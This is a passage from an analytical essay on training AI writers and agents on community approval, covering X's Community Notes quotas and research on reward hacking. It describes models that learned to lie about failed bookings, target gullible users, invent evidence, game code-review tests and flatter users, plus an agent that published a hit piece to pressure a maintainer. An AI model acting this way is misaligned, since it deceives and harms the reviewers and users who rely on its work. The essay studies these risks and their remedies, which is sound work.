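A note appears under the post once its score passes a threshold that X sets. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to be judged helpful and 5 to be judged not helpful. The algorithm also pulls every score toward zero, which a note with few ratings can't overcome. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, describes a further filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply between camps. Most notes never get a verdict and stay marked "needs more ratings."

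The intercept has one advantage over upvotes as a possible reward, which is that a model can't raise it by pleasing only one side. But it still measures what raters accept, so a false note can score well if people who disagree about politics share the same mistaken belief.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed using the intercept in this way. Their reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) would work as follows:

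1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of rater would judge a note.
2. The system uses those simulated ratings to calculate the intercept that the note could expect.
3. Training adjusts the note-writing model to raise that expected intercept.

The language model could therefore try thousands of drafts without any volunteer reading them. New ratings of published notes would show where the predictions were wrong. This is archive training with a live check, but the check is continuous and its results can be used for further training.

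Li and colleagues name four risks. A model that maximizes helpfulness scores may learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate, and could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Human writers may lose interest if AI writes notes before they do, and some of them may stop rating too. Notes may converge on the bland style least likely to offend. And AI can produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

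They expect any simple version of their method to produce this blandness, because the model would find a safe formula and stick to it. To counter this, they suggest also rewarding notes with an unusual style or approach. Because raters might fall for a polished but false note, they also suggest having one AI attack the note while another defends it. Neither suggestion deals with the volume of notes, which X has tried to control through rules for the developers.

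### Earning the right to publish

Anyone can build an AI writer for Community Notes, but it must pass a test before volunteers see its work. Miller and colleagues describe automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. A small model trained on past ratings also scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must outscore the weakest fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

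The test is easy to pass. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 13 never submitted 50 notes and only 5 failed on quality. The other 47 passed, though 15 of those never published anything. The test is useful mainly because it lets developers make elementary mistakes without wasting volunteers' time. An open-source project could similarly require an agent to pass the tests on 50 old bugs before it opens a pull request.

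After the test, raters see purple text on the rating form that identifies each note as AI-generated. The number of notes an account may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (all counted notes)

The hit rate's denominator includes notes that are still waiting for a verdict. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, to avoid punishing writers for choosing obscure posts. Writers with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and those with 20% can write the maximum of 500.

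For example, suppose an AI writer has been submitting 100 notes a day, and 1,000 of its notes from the past 14 days count. Raters have found 180 of them helpful and 40 not helpful, and the other 780 are undecided. Between hit rates of 10% and 15%, each extra percentage point is worth 30 notes a day:

hit rate = (180 − 40) / 1,000 = 14%

quota = 50 + 3,000 × (0.14 − 0.10) = 170 notes a day

Suppose the writer had spotted the 40 unpopular notes early and deleted them. X still counts deleted notes in the total, but no longer counts them as rejections. The hit rate would be 18%, and since each point above 15% adds 60 notes, the quota would rise to 380. Developers therefore have a strong reason to delete notes that seem likely to be rejected.

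A writer's quota also falls to two notes a day if raters reject at least eight of its last ten notes with verdicts. The quota can't rise above five times the writer's recent daily average, though this cap is never lower than five notes a day.

X also controls which posts the AI writers can work on. They choose from feeds of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or in other ways, such as asking Grok, the company's chatbot, whether the post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. Only writers with a good record can use the larger feeds, where fewer users have flagged each post.

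Under these rules, a developer that explored on live raters would lose most of its quota through failures. It makes more sense to experiment against predicted ratings and submit only the best results. The quota therefore protects volunteers from exploration, the part of reinforcement learning that would bother them most, and nobody has to know whether a developer is training a model for this to work.

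### The Community Writer

The largest AI writer belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. Miller and colleagues, who all work there, call it the Community Writer. It uses two language models. One is an ordinary version of Grok with detailed instructions, and the other is CN Grok, the version trained on what people had found helpful, though Miller and colleagues don't call that training reinforcement learning.

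Most of the system exists to decide what not to publish. A model first predicts whether a post will get a helpful note from anyone, and drops most of the unpromising ones. The two language models then research the post and write up to three drafts each, unless they decide it doesn't need a note. The same scoring model as in the entry test picks the best draft from each. Several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors, examine what is left:

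- A specially trained version of Grok predicts whether raters will find the note helpful.
- Another filter compares the note with the system's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, to avoid repeating a mistake.
- A third checks screenshots of the sources against any picture or video in the post.

During four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed supplied about 683,000 posts. About 117,000 passed the first prediction, and the system drafted notes for 77,000 of them. It submitted notes on only about 9,000 posts, so the volunteers never saw most of the drafts. Of those 9,000 posts, 946 ended up with a helpful note.

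Selection of this kind, which the Zurich researchers also used, can shape what raters see as much as training does, but unlike training, it is easy to undo. If a community withdrew its permission, SpaceXAI could delete the list of 200 recent notes the same day.

After submitting a note, the system checks every minute for new ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and predicts the note's final status. It can delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts failure with enough confidence. This spares other volunteers from rating a note that will probably fail, but it also means that three early ratings can lead to the deletion of a note that later raters might have liked. Sometimes the system writes a revised note for the same post one to three hours later.

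### More notes for fewer ratings

Miller and colleagues report that in those four weeks the Community Writer produced 41% of all notes proposed on X and 52% of those that earned helpful status, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that became helpful, compared with 17% for notes by top writers, the small group of contributors with the best records. The Community Writer needed fewer ratings partly because a deleted note stops collecting them.

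In Purnell's data, AI writers produced 0.2% of notes in September 2025 and 12.7% in March 2026. Three months later, one company's system was writing two-fifths of all notes. Miller and colleagues say AI writers helped increase the daily number of helpful notes from all sources by 86% within about a year.

Independent comparisons are less flattering, and the answer depends on which notes the researchers compare.

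| Comparison | AI notes that became helpful | Human notes that became helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: one AI writer and people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: the same, using only people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Purnell, writing for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes most regulation in this area, attributes the AI writers' lead to better sourcing and more neutral language. Those may contribute, but much of the lead in Purnell's figures seems to come from the choice of posts. Human notes did twice as well on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer had chosen as they did in general. AI writers work from feeds of posts that people have already flagged, while human contributors write about anything, including a lot of cryptocurrency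 spam.

Li and Bakker's writer lost the direct comparison partly because it started late. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and earlier notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. This restriction left so few ratings that hardly any note reached helpful status, and the difference in the last row of the table could be chance. Columbia Journalism Review reports that raters seemed to judge AI and human notes helpful about equally often, though the results differed widely between AI writers.

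Li and Bakker also looked at more than 108,000 individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral raters, almost as much higher among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. They emphasize in their abstract that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, which is accurate but obscures how uneven the gain was. Training a model on the average rating would have done little to correct this. The intercept is a better reward in this respect, because further gains among left-leaning raters alone wouldn't raise it much.

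Their study is only partly independent, since both of them had proposed RLCF with X's staff and had built the AI writer they were testing. But X's public data lets outsiders check the study's claims much more thoroughly than they can check Cursor's or Meta's live tests.

### What happened to the four risks

These studies measure what raters think, so none of them settles whether AI notes are persuasive but wrong. Purnell finds that raters who disliked a note called it incorrect about 32% of the time, whether a person or an AI had written it. This figure would not show whether a model had become good at fooling raters.

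Human participation shows signs of trouble, but they began before the AI writers arrived. The news site Indicator found that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of a later group. Indicator also describes research that found declines in note requests, contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch, though a related paper found no evidence that Grok caused the drop in notes. Purnell found human output fairly steady through February 2026, at roughly 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month.

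Miller and colleagues conclude that the AI writers add to human work. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% have notes only from AI, which they take to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. People may also have stopped looking for posts that need notes because they found that the bot usually writes one first. The Community Writer submitted the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and somebody else both wrote one. We would need to follow individual contributors over time to tell satisfaction from discouragement.

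None of these studies measures whether notes are becoming more alike. They probably are, since a single system now writes half of the notes people see and rejects drafts that resemble its recent failures.

As for overload, 54% of the notes without a verdict in June had fewer than 10 ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing. Raters' effort does seem to go further on AI notes. Purnell counts 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed and 908 for every human one. At Purnell's assumed minute and a half per rating, 304 ratings still take volunteers more than seven hours. Some of that time goes to notes that raters considered unnecessary. When raters marked an AI note not helpful, about half of them said the post didn't need a note, compared with 42% for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, although the post was a joke.

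Purnell would reduce the raters' workload by letting AI systems rate notes too, with less weight than people. That might clear the backlog, but it would remove the main safeguard in Li and colleagues' proposal, that only people rate notes, and part of a model's reward would then come from other models' ratings.

### Accurate notes that never appeared

A bridging algorithm can also withhold approval from a note that is right. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumors for several cycles, describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. A right-wing influencer had posted screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating its totals, and Elon Musk helped to spread the allegation. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and fact-checkers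 quickly wrote about it. People and AI writers both submitted notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

This limits what a model can learn from the verdicts. An accurate note on a bitterly partisan subject is hard to tell from a useless one by its verdict, since neither reaches helpful status. Rewarding helpful status therefore creates an incentive to avoid such subjects. The Community Writer already has a component that predicts which posts will get a helpful note and discards most of the others. This saves raters' time, but it may also mean that the least effort goes into disputes where a correction would matter most.

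AI writers still cover political topics, though. In Purnell's data, X showed 15.8% of the AI notes on political topics, compared with 5.7% of the human ones. Some of that gap may exist because AI writers chose easier political posts, but raters from both camps still accepted the corrections that appeared.

DiResta's own bot had a more basic problem that no training reward could fix. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already announced.

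### Who gave permission?

X governs Community Notes and also runs the largest AI writer, so in practice it gave itself the community's permission. It was open about what it was doing. When it announced the AI writers in July 2025, it said that "rating feedback from the community can help develop AI agents," as quoted in Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes*. But the announcement didn't ask contributors for permission, and Miller and colleagues describe no vote or consultation among them.

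It is unclear whether Community Notes has a community that could give permission, as Zent and colleagues define the term. They distinguish a community, whose members share an identity, norms and lasting goals, from a platform that only gives people somewhere to gather. Community Notes contributors have a common task and published standards, but they don't choose who runs the program, as members of many volunteer projects can. The rating system also collects separate judgments rather than relying on discussion.

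Individual raters have some power to refuse. They can see which notes come from AI and can choose not to rate them. They can also vote a note down, and an AI note appears only if enough people support it. This gives raters some control over what X publishes. Neither the Linux maintainers nor the members of r/ChangeMyView could knowingly exercise that kind of control.

Miller and colleagues mention no way for a rater to judge an AI note without contributing to the data that improve AI writers. Rejecting the note contributes too, since a rejection is as informative as an approval. So does rating only human notes, because those ratings are also useful for training. X could let people mark their ratings as usable for scoring notes but not for training AI writers. It would lose some training data but learn how many volunteers object.

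X gives contributors more of a say in Collaborative Notes, a feature it launched in February 2026. Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to their ratings and written suggestions. This resembles the discussion that Zent and colleagues want, because people can give reasons. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, who oversees the program, as saying that suggestions might later reach the other AI writers.

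In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But they reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few contributors took part. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and additional context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. Some suggestions objected to AI itself, and these were common enough for De and colleagues to give them their own category. Contributors can thus correct Grok's facts fairly effectively but have much less influence over whether Grok writes the note.

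### The host as the largest contributor

The quotas strictly limit each account, but not the total amount of AI writing. In June, the Community Writer used several accounts to submit notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days, or roughly 1,400 a day, nearly three times the maximum for one writer. An outside developer might be able to do the same, though X could cap the total. A maintainer who agreed to at most 20 labeled patches a month would not want 20 from each of six accounts with the same owner.

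It has also been hard to tell who runs the AI accounts. Purnell says that their operators are unknown, then argues against state AI laws on the grounds that small operators, often individuals, run the most productive ones. DiResta reported in October 2026 that X itself runs the six that dominate the program. Purnell's data end in March, so the leading accounts may have changed, but the claim about small operators looks doubtful. X's published code now lists the accounts that the Community Writer has used. An "AI" label without the owner's name leaves out something raters would reasonably want to know.

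SpaceXAI's position also affects how much readers can rely on its own study. To their credit, Miller and colleagues froze the system during the measurements, published its code and reported its deletions alongside its rejections. But their main measure of success is the verdict that the system's components were built to predict. They also compare the Community Writer with all other AI writers combined, without adjusting for running costs or the feeds each one uses, so the comparison can't show whether training on ratings produces better notes than a good set of instructions.

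The rules on training are the least equal part of the arrangement. Miller and colleagues stress that their system uses only the public interface and is subject to the same limits as everyone else's. They add in a footnote that X prohibits using its interfaces or content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model." So an outside developer can run an AI writer, study its ratings and improve its instructions, but can't use X's content to train a large general-purpose model. SpaceXAI, by contrast, has trained versions of Grok on Community Notes data, both to write notes and to filter them.

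A community might reasonably choose a rule like this because its raters don't want to work for every AI company at once, or because one trainer is easier to watch than twenty. Here, though, the company that wrote the rule also gains from it, and volunteers who dislike the arrangement can't revoke the privilege or transfer it to someone else. To stop supplying the ratings, they have to stop rating human notes as well.

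## Does rewarding acceptance teach a model to manipulate?

Quotas, labels and permission limit what a model may send to a community, but they don't determine what the model learns from a favorable verdict. A contribution can win approval through its quality, q, or through its influence on the person judging it, m. A clear explanation that helps a maintainer check a patch counts as quality, because it gives the maintainer better grounds for deciding. Influence is anything that raises the chance of approval without improving those grounds.

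In a simple version, q is 1 if a patch fixes the bug and 0 if it doesn't, and m is 1 if the description sounds confident and 0 if it doesn't:

P(accept) = 0.3 + 0.4q + 0.2m

This maintainer cares twice as much about correctness as about tone. But training learns from differences between attempts, so it also matters how often the model tries each thing. Suppose the bug is hard and only 5% of attempts fix it, while half of the descriptions sound confident. If the two vary independently, the simplest form of reinforcement learning pushes the model toward a behavior in proportion to its effect on the reward times p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that show it:

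push toward correct fixes = 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.019

push toward confident descriptions = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

The push toward sounding confident is more than twice as strong as the push toward correct fixes, because sounding confident is easier. Once nearly every description sounds confident, the model can gain little more reward that way, and most of the remaining signal comes from correct fixes. The pressure to influence the maintainer might therefore be temporary. The outcome is worse if confidence stops the maintainer from checking, because correct and incorrect fixes then earn the same reward and nothing pushes the model toward the correct ones.

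Influence could take several forms in a commons:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Praising a forum member's reasoning before asking for a delta |
| Overconfident explanation | Stating that a patch passes tests the model never ran |
| Choosing lenient reviewers | Sending patches to projects that merge almost anything |
| Persistence | Restoring a reverted wiki edit until the other editor gives up |
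| False identity | Claiming to be a nurse in a debate about hospitals |
| Pressure | Accusing a maintainer of prejudice in public |

Some of these tactics are not strictly manipulation. Choosing a lenient reviewer changes nobody's judgment, and a contributor who patiently answers every objection may be doing just what the project wants. A reward of 1 or 0 doesn't distinguish between these cases. Training can reinforce a tactic only after a model tries it, but today's models try such tactics with little prompting. The AI accounts in the Zurich experiment invented life stories without any training on live verdicts.

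### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration with small models and simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. In one, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or steal.

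The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only a minority would reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected this behavior because they didn't include the cues that triggered it.

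A commons would give a model plenty of such cues, because maintainers' past reviews and forum members' old comments are public. If a model had access to these records during training, and a certain approach worked on a certain kind of reviewer, the reward would strengthen its tendency to use that approach on those reviewers, even if it had no plan to do so.

However, Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behavior, and they concede that one of the settings was unrealistic. Their experiments show what training does when some reviewers are easy to game, but they can't show how many maintainers or editors are that easy to game.

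### Competing for buyers, voters and followers

Contributors to a forum also compete with one another for approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition by having small Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different biographies, compared two versions of each message. The researchers trained the models on the versions that most of this audience preferred and, in a second method, on the audience's reasons too. GPT-4o then checked the messages for various faults. These are the shares with each fault before and after training by the second method:

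| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most of the faults became more common, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model raised the death toll of a real bombing from 78 to 80. But the paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, refers to Qwen's rise from under 2% of posts to under 5%. Llama's posts became more accurate. Llama's misrepresentation increased, but by less than the results varied when the same check was repeated on the untrained model.

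The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of giving them biographies, training still increased approval of the models. Populism and misrepresentation again rose on average, but campaign disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

Real people preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training to those it wrote before in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Misrepresentation in the pitches, as measured by GPT-4o, had risen by only about a third of a percentage point. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal, almost all of the advantage came from something else, such as livelier writing. This is mildly good news for supporters of training on verdicts, because it means a model can win more approval without lying much more. But livelier writing doesn't make the product any better, so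 the gain could still be mostly manipulation.

### A prosecutor who invents evidence

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they rewarded persuasion directly. They turned 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and was supposed to use only the listed evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror, who gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

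The researchers trained 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the prosecutor for 100 steps. With a stubborn juror, who started at a probability of 0.1, the average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The researchers also counted how many of 11 misaligned tactics, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change their mind, were used in each trial, and the average rose by more than a quarter. The trained models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

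The smaller model included false information in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. If this effect carries over to people, the communities with the highest standards could face the most manipulation, at least when the model can't meet those standards honestly.

Across 8,800 trials, the tactics associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief included logical argument as well as misrepresentation and invented evidence. As with the confident patch descriptions, the reward didn't distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, and Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favor whichever successful tactics were easiest to discover.

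The models also became worse at recognizing invented claims as false, so some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deceit. A maintainer who merges a bad patch because of an invented test result is harmed just as much either way. But the distinction matters to the model's developer, who can't rely on signs of intentional deception to find the problem.

### What real audiences have done

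Most of these audiences were simulated, and simulated jurors may not behave like real maintainers. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication, which might reduce the problem. For example, a maintainer can run the patch, and a Wikipedia editor can open the source. Others in the thread may also catch what one reader misses.

The problem also arose with real users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory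 and newer data, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

Users who tried the new model in small-scale tests before the launch liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' verdict. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday. Live feedback helped expose the problem quickly, as supporters of real-world training would predict, but only after the company looked beyond the kind of approval it had rewarded. Meta's chatbot, with its endless goodbyes, is a similar case. Han and colleagues warn that their prediction of hearts, used alone, would mainly measure a positive tone.

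The largest study with real people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. It also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by producing a lot of relevant information quickly, so some of the inaccuracy may come from making more claims than they could support. The errors evidently didn't put participants off enough to cancel the gain in persuasion.

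*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that manipulation always helps a model succeed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In one condition, they told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, but using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. A reward for success might therefore reinforce manipulation only in some settings. But the experiments varied the model's instructions and did not train it, and training would tend to select the particular tactics that work.

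### When the model can't get the answer right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to code review. They trained a small model to write programs and, to imitate a hurried human check, rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Ten students then judged programs written before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before the training and 47.9% of those written after it. Their overall approval rose by 14 percentage points, though the programs were barely more correct. After the training, the wrong programs were harder to read and better at passing the kind of simple tests the students wrote.

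These figures probably overstate what ordinary training would do. A later critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code behind the study. In a separate experiment on reading comprehension, Wen's team had trained the model on stories cut so short that it lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions, and had given the reward model none of the stories. When the critics supplied the missing text, used a newer model and made a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

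The ICLR Blogposts article examined the programming experiment less thoroughly and did not repeat the tests with people. But it found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and that a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged the dense, unreadable code. The article still accepts that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

The original results and the critique are compatible. The model mostly became more accurate when it had the information it needed, but when it couldn't work out the right answer, it could raise its reward only by sounding right. A developer could apply this to pull requests by training only on bugs that the model can already fix some of the time, and by giving it the whole project to read. The model would still have an incentive to influence reviewers, but it would be more likely to earn its reward by writing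 better code.

None of these experiments took place in a commons, so nobody knows how large the effect would be there. It is probably smallest where reviewers can check the work themselves, as with a short patch that comes with tests, and largest on r/ChangeMyView, where the original poster often can't check a stranger's personal story. Community Notes falls in between, since raters can open the sources but may still approve notes that are persuasive but inaccurate.

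### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh had closed it because matplotlib requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change.

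In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh recounts that the agent then published an attack titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice and of rejecting the code out of insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", but it later apologized.

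The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement in a later installment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software, and supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but also wrote "I did tell it what to say", apparently omitting a "not". After hearing about the angry reaction, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and left it running.

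The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent.

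The attack shows how easy it now is to research a reviewer and publish an accusation, but it is not evidence that training on merges causes such behavior. The operator switched between models from several companies, and The Shamblog's account gives no indication that anyone trained them on what happened to the agent's pull requests. The personality file and the lack of supervision are much more likely explanations.

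A model trained on merges could learn from an attack like this one only if the attack led to a merge. If even one maintainer gave in to avoid a public fight, the model would be rewarded, and the record would show an ordinary merge.

### Rewarding the means as well as the result

The most direct remedy is to make manipulation cost the model something. Wei and colleagues had a language model look for each of the 11 misaligned tactics and subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each one it found. Leaving out the formatting bonus:

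reward = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics

A prosecutor who uses two misaligned tactics to raise the probability of conviction from 0.1 to 0.8 gets a reward of 0.1, which is the 0.7 increase minus a 0.6 penalty for the tactics. One who raises it from 0.1 to only 0.4 by honest argument gets 0.3. After 200 steps of this training, the use of misaligned tactics had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on honest arguments by a stronger model, it fell by 72% for the smaller model and about 60% for the larger one.

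The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. When they trained with the penalty alone, their effect on the juror's belief grew by about a quarter. When the reward depended only on the juror's belief, that effect grew by three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. The smaller gain is acceptable for a community that wants honest contributions, but a developer competing for merges may not accept it.

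Milder measures did little once training began. Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect wore off as they trained on the juror's belief. Their written reasoning correctly identified the prohibited tactics, but the models used them anyway. Teaching the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at detection but hardly changed how they argued.

The penalty also depends on what the judging model can detect. Wei and colleagues used the same model to penalize tactics during training and to count them afterwards, so part of the measured improvement may come from a shift to manipulation that the model misses. Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about tickets and began talking users out of their trips, for example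 by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In code review, it is simpler to police how a model wins acceptance, because many claims in a patch description are easy to check. If the model says it ran the tests, the developer's logs will show whether it did. The developer could also have a separate model write a plain description from the code itself. The model in training then couldn't use the description to flatter or mislead anyone, though it could still write code that looks better than it is.

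### Hiding who the reviewer is

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will judge its answers. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, but it can't adapt its approach to one person. A developer could keep the model similarly uninformed in a commons by removing names from the discussions it reads and blocking its access to people's profiles and past comments. The developer could also choose which bugs the model works on, so that it can't learn to seek out lenient projects.

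Hiding people's identities from the model is easy and withholds little that it legitimately needs. A good contributor adapts to a project's conventions, but the model can learn those from the project's written guides. Hiding identities would also have denied MJ Rathbun the material for a personal attack. It doesn't stop flattery or false confidence that works on most people, and the model can still learn about people from their replies. In the therapy experiment, the model learned to target vulnerable users even when the researchers didn't tell it that those users were gullible. Hiding identities is therefore more useful when the model gets a single verdict than in a long debate.

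### Counting complaints

A developer could also let people report an agent and subtract a penalty from its reward for each report. This would work well against persistence and pressure, because people notice when they are being pestered. But the right penalty is hard to set. Suppose that pestering maintainers raises the merge rate from 30% to 40%, and that one in ten of those pestered complains. If a merge earns a reward of 1, pestering gains the agent 0.1 on average, so the penalty for each complaint has to exceed 1 to outweigh the gain. If only one in a hundred complains, it has to exceed 10.

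Such large penalties create other problems. A few people who dislike AI could report every patch, and the agent would learn more from them than from everyone else. Training might also teach it to avoid projects whose members complain, or to prevent complaints with charming apologies. Reporting also takes up volunteers' time. And complaints rarely expose flattery or convincing falsehoods, because the people who fall for them are satisfied.

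### Waiting for the consequences

The remaining remedy is to delay the reward until the results are known. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. For a patch, the developer might wait three months and give the full reward only if nobody had reversed the change or reopened the bug. A model that charmed the maintainer into accepting a bad patch would then lose some of the reward when the bug came back.

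The delay would be a drawback because the data would be far from on-policy. Han and colleagues also caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict than hearts, which makes it harder to train a reward model to predict them instead of waiting. In an obscure part of a project, a bad patch may also survive for years because nobody runs the code.

What the developer measures after the wait also matters. Unlike a reopened bug, which is a fact about the software, long-term satisfaction is still somebody's opinion, and a model may learn to shape it over many conversations. Williams and colleagues rewarded their models over conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behavior, but training was unstable at that length. They expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

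Delayed rewards are therefore much more promising for software than for debate. A patch with a false description may fail within the three months, but a forum member persuaded by an invented story may never find out that it was false, so the delta will still look earned.

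## Does a community's verdict still measure quality once models are trained on it?

When a false patch description fools a maintainer, it also harms the people who rely on the merge, most of whom never see the review. People who install matplotlib, and programmers whose software depends on it, assume that a competent person has read each change. Wikipedia readers assume that editors would have removed obvious nonsense. Checking for themselves would take hours or skills they don't have, so they use the community's verdict.

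Any number of people can rely on the same verdict, so they all lose something when it becomes less reliable. If a developer trains a model that gets bad patches merged, the developer benefits, but the software gets worse for everyone who uses it, including people who have never heard of the developer.

### How much a merge is worth as evidence

Suppose people submit 1,000 contributions to a project and half are sound. If reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, they accept 450 sound contributions and 50 unsound ones, so 90% of the accepted work is sound. Acceptance is 9-to-1 evidence of soundness, because reviewers are nine times as likely to accept a sound contribution as an unsound one.

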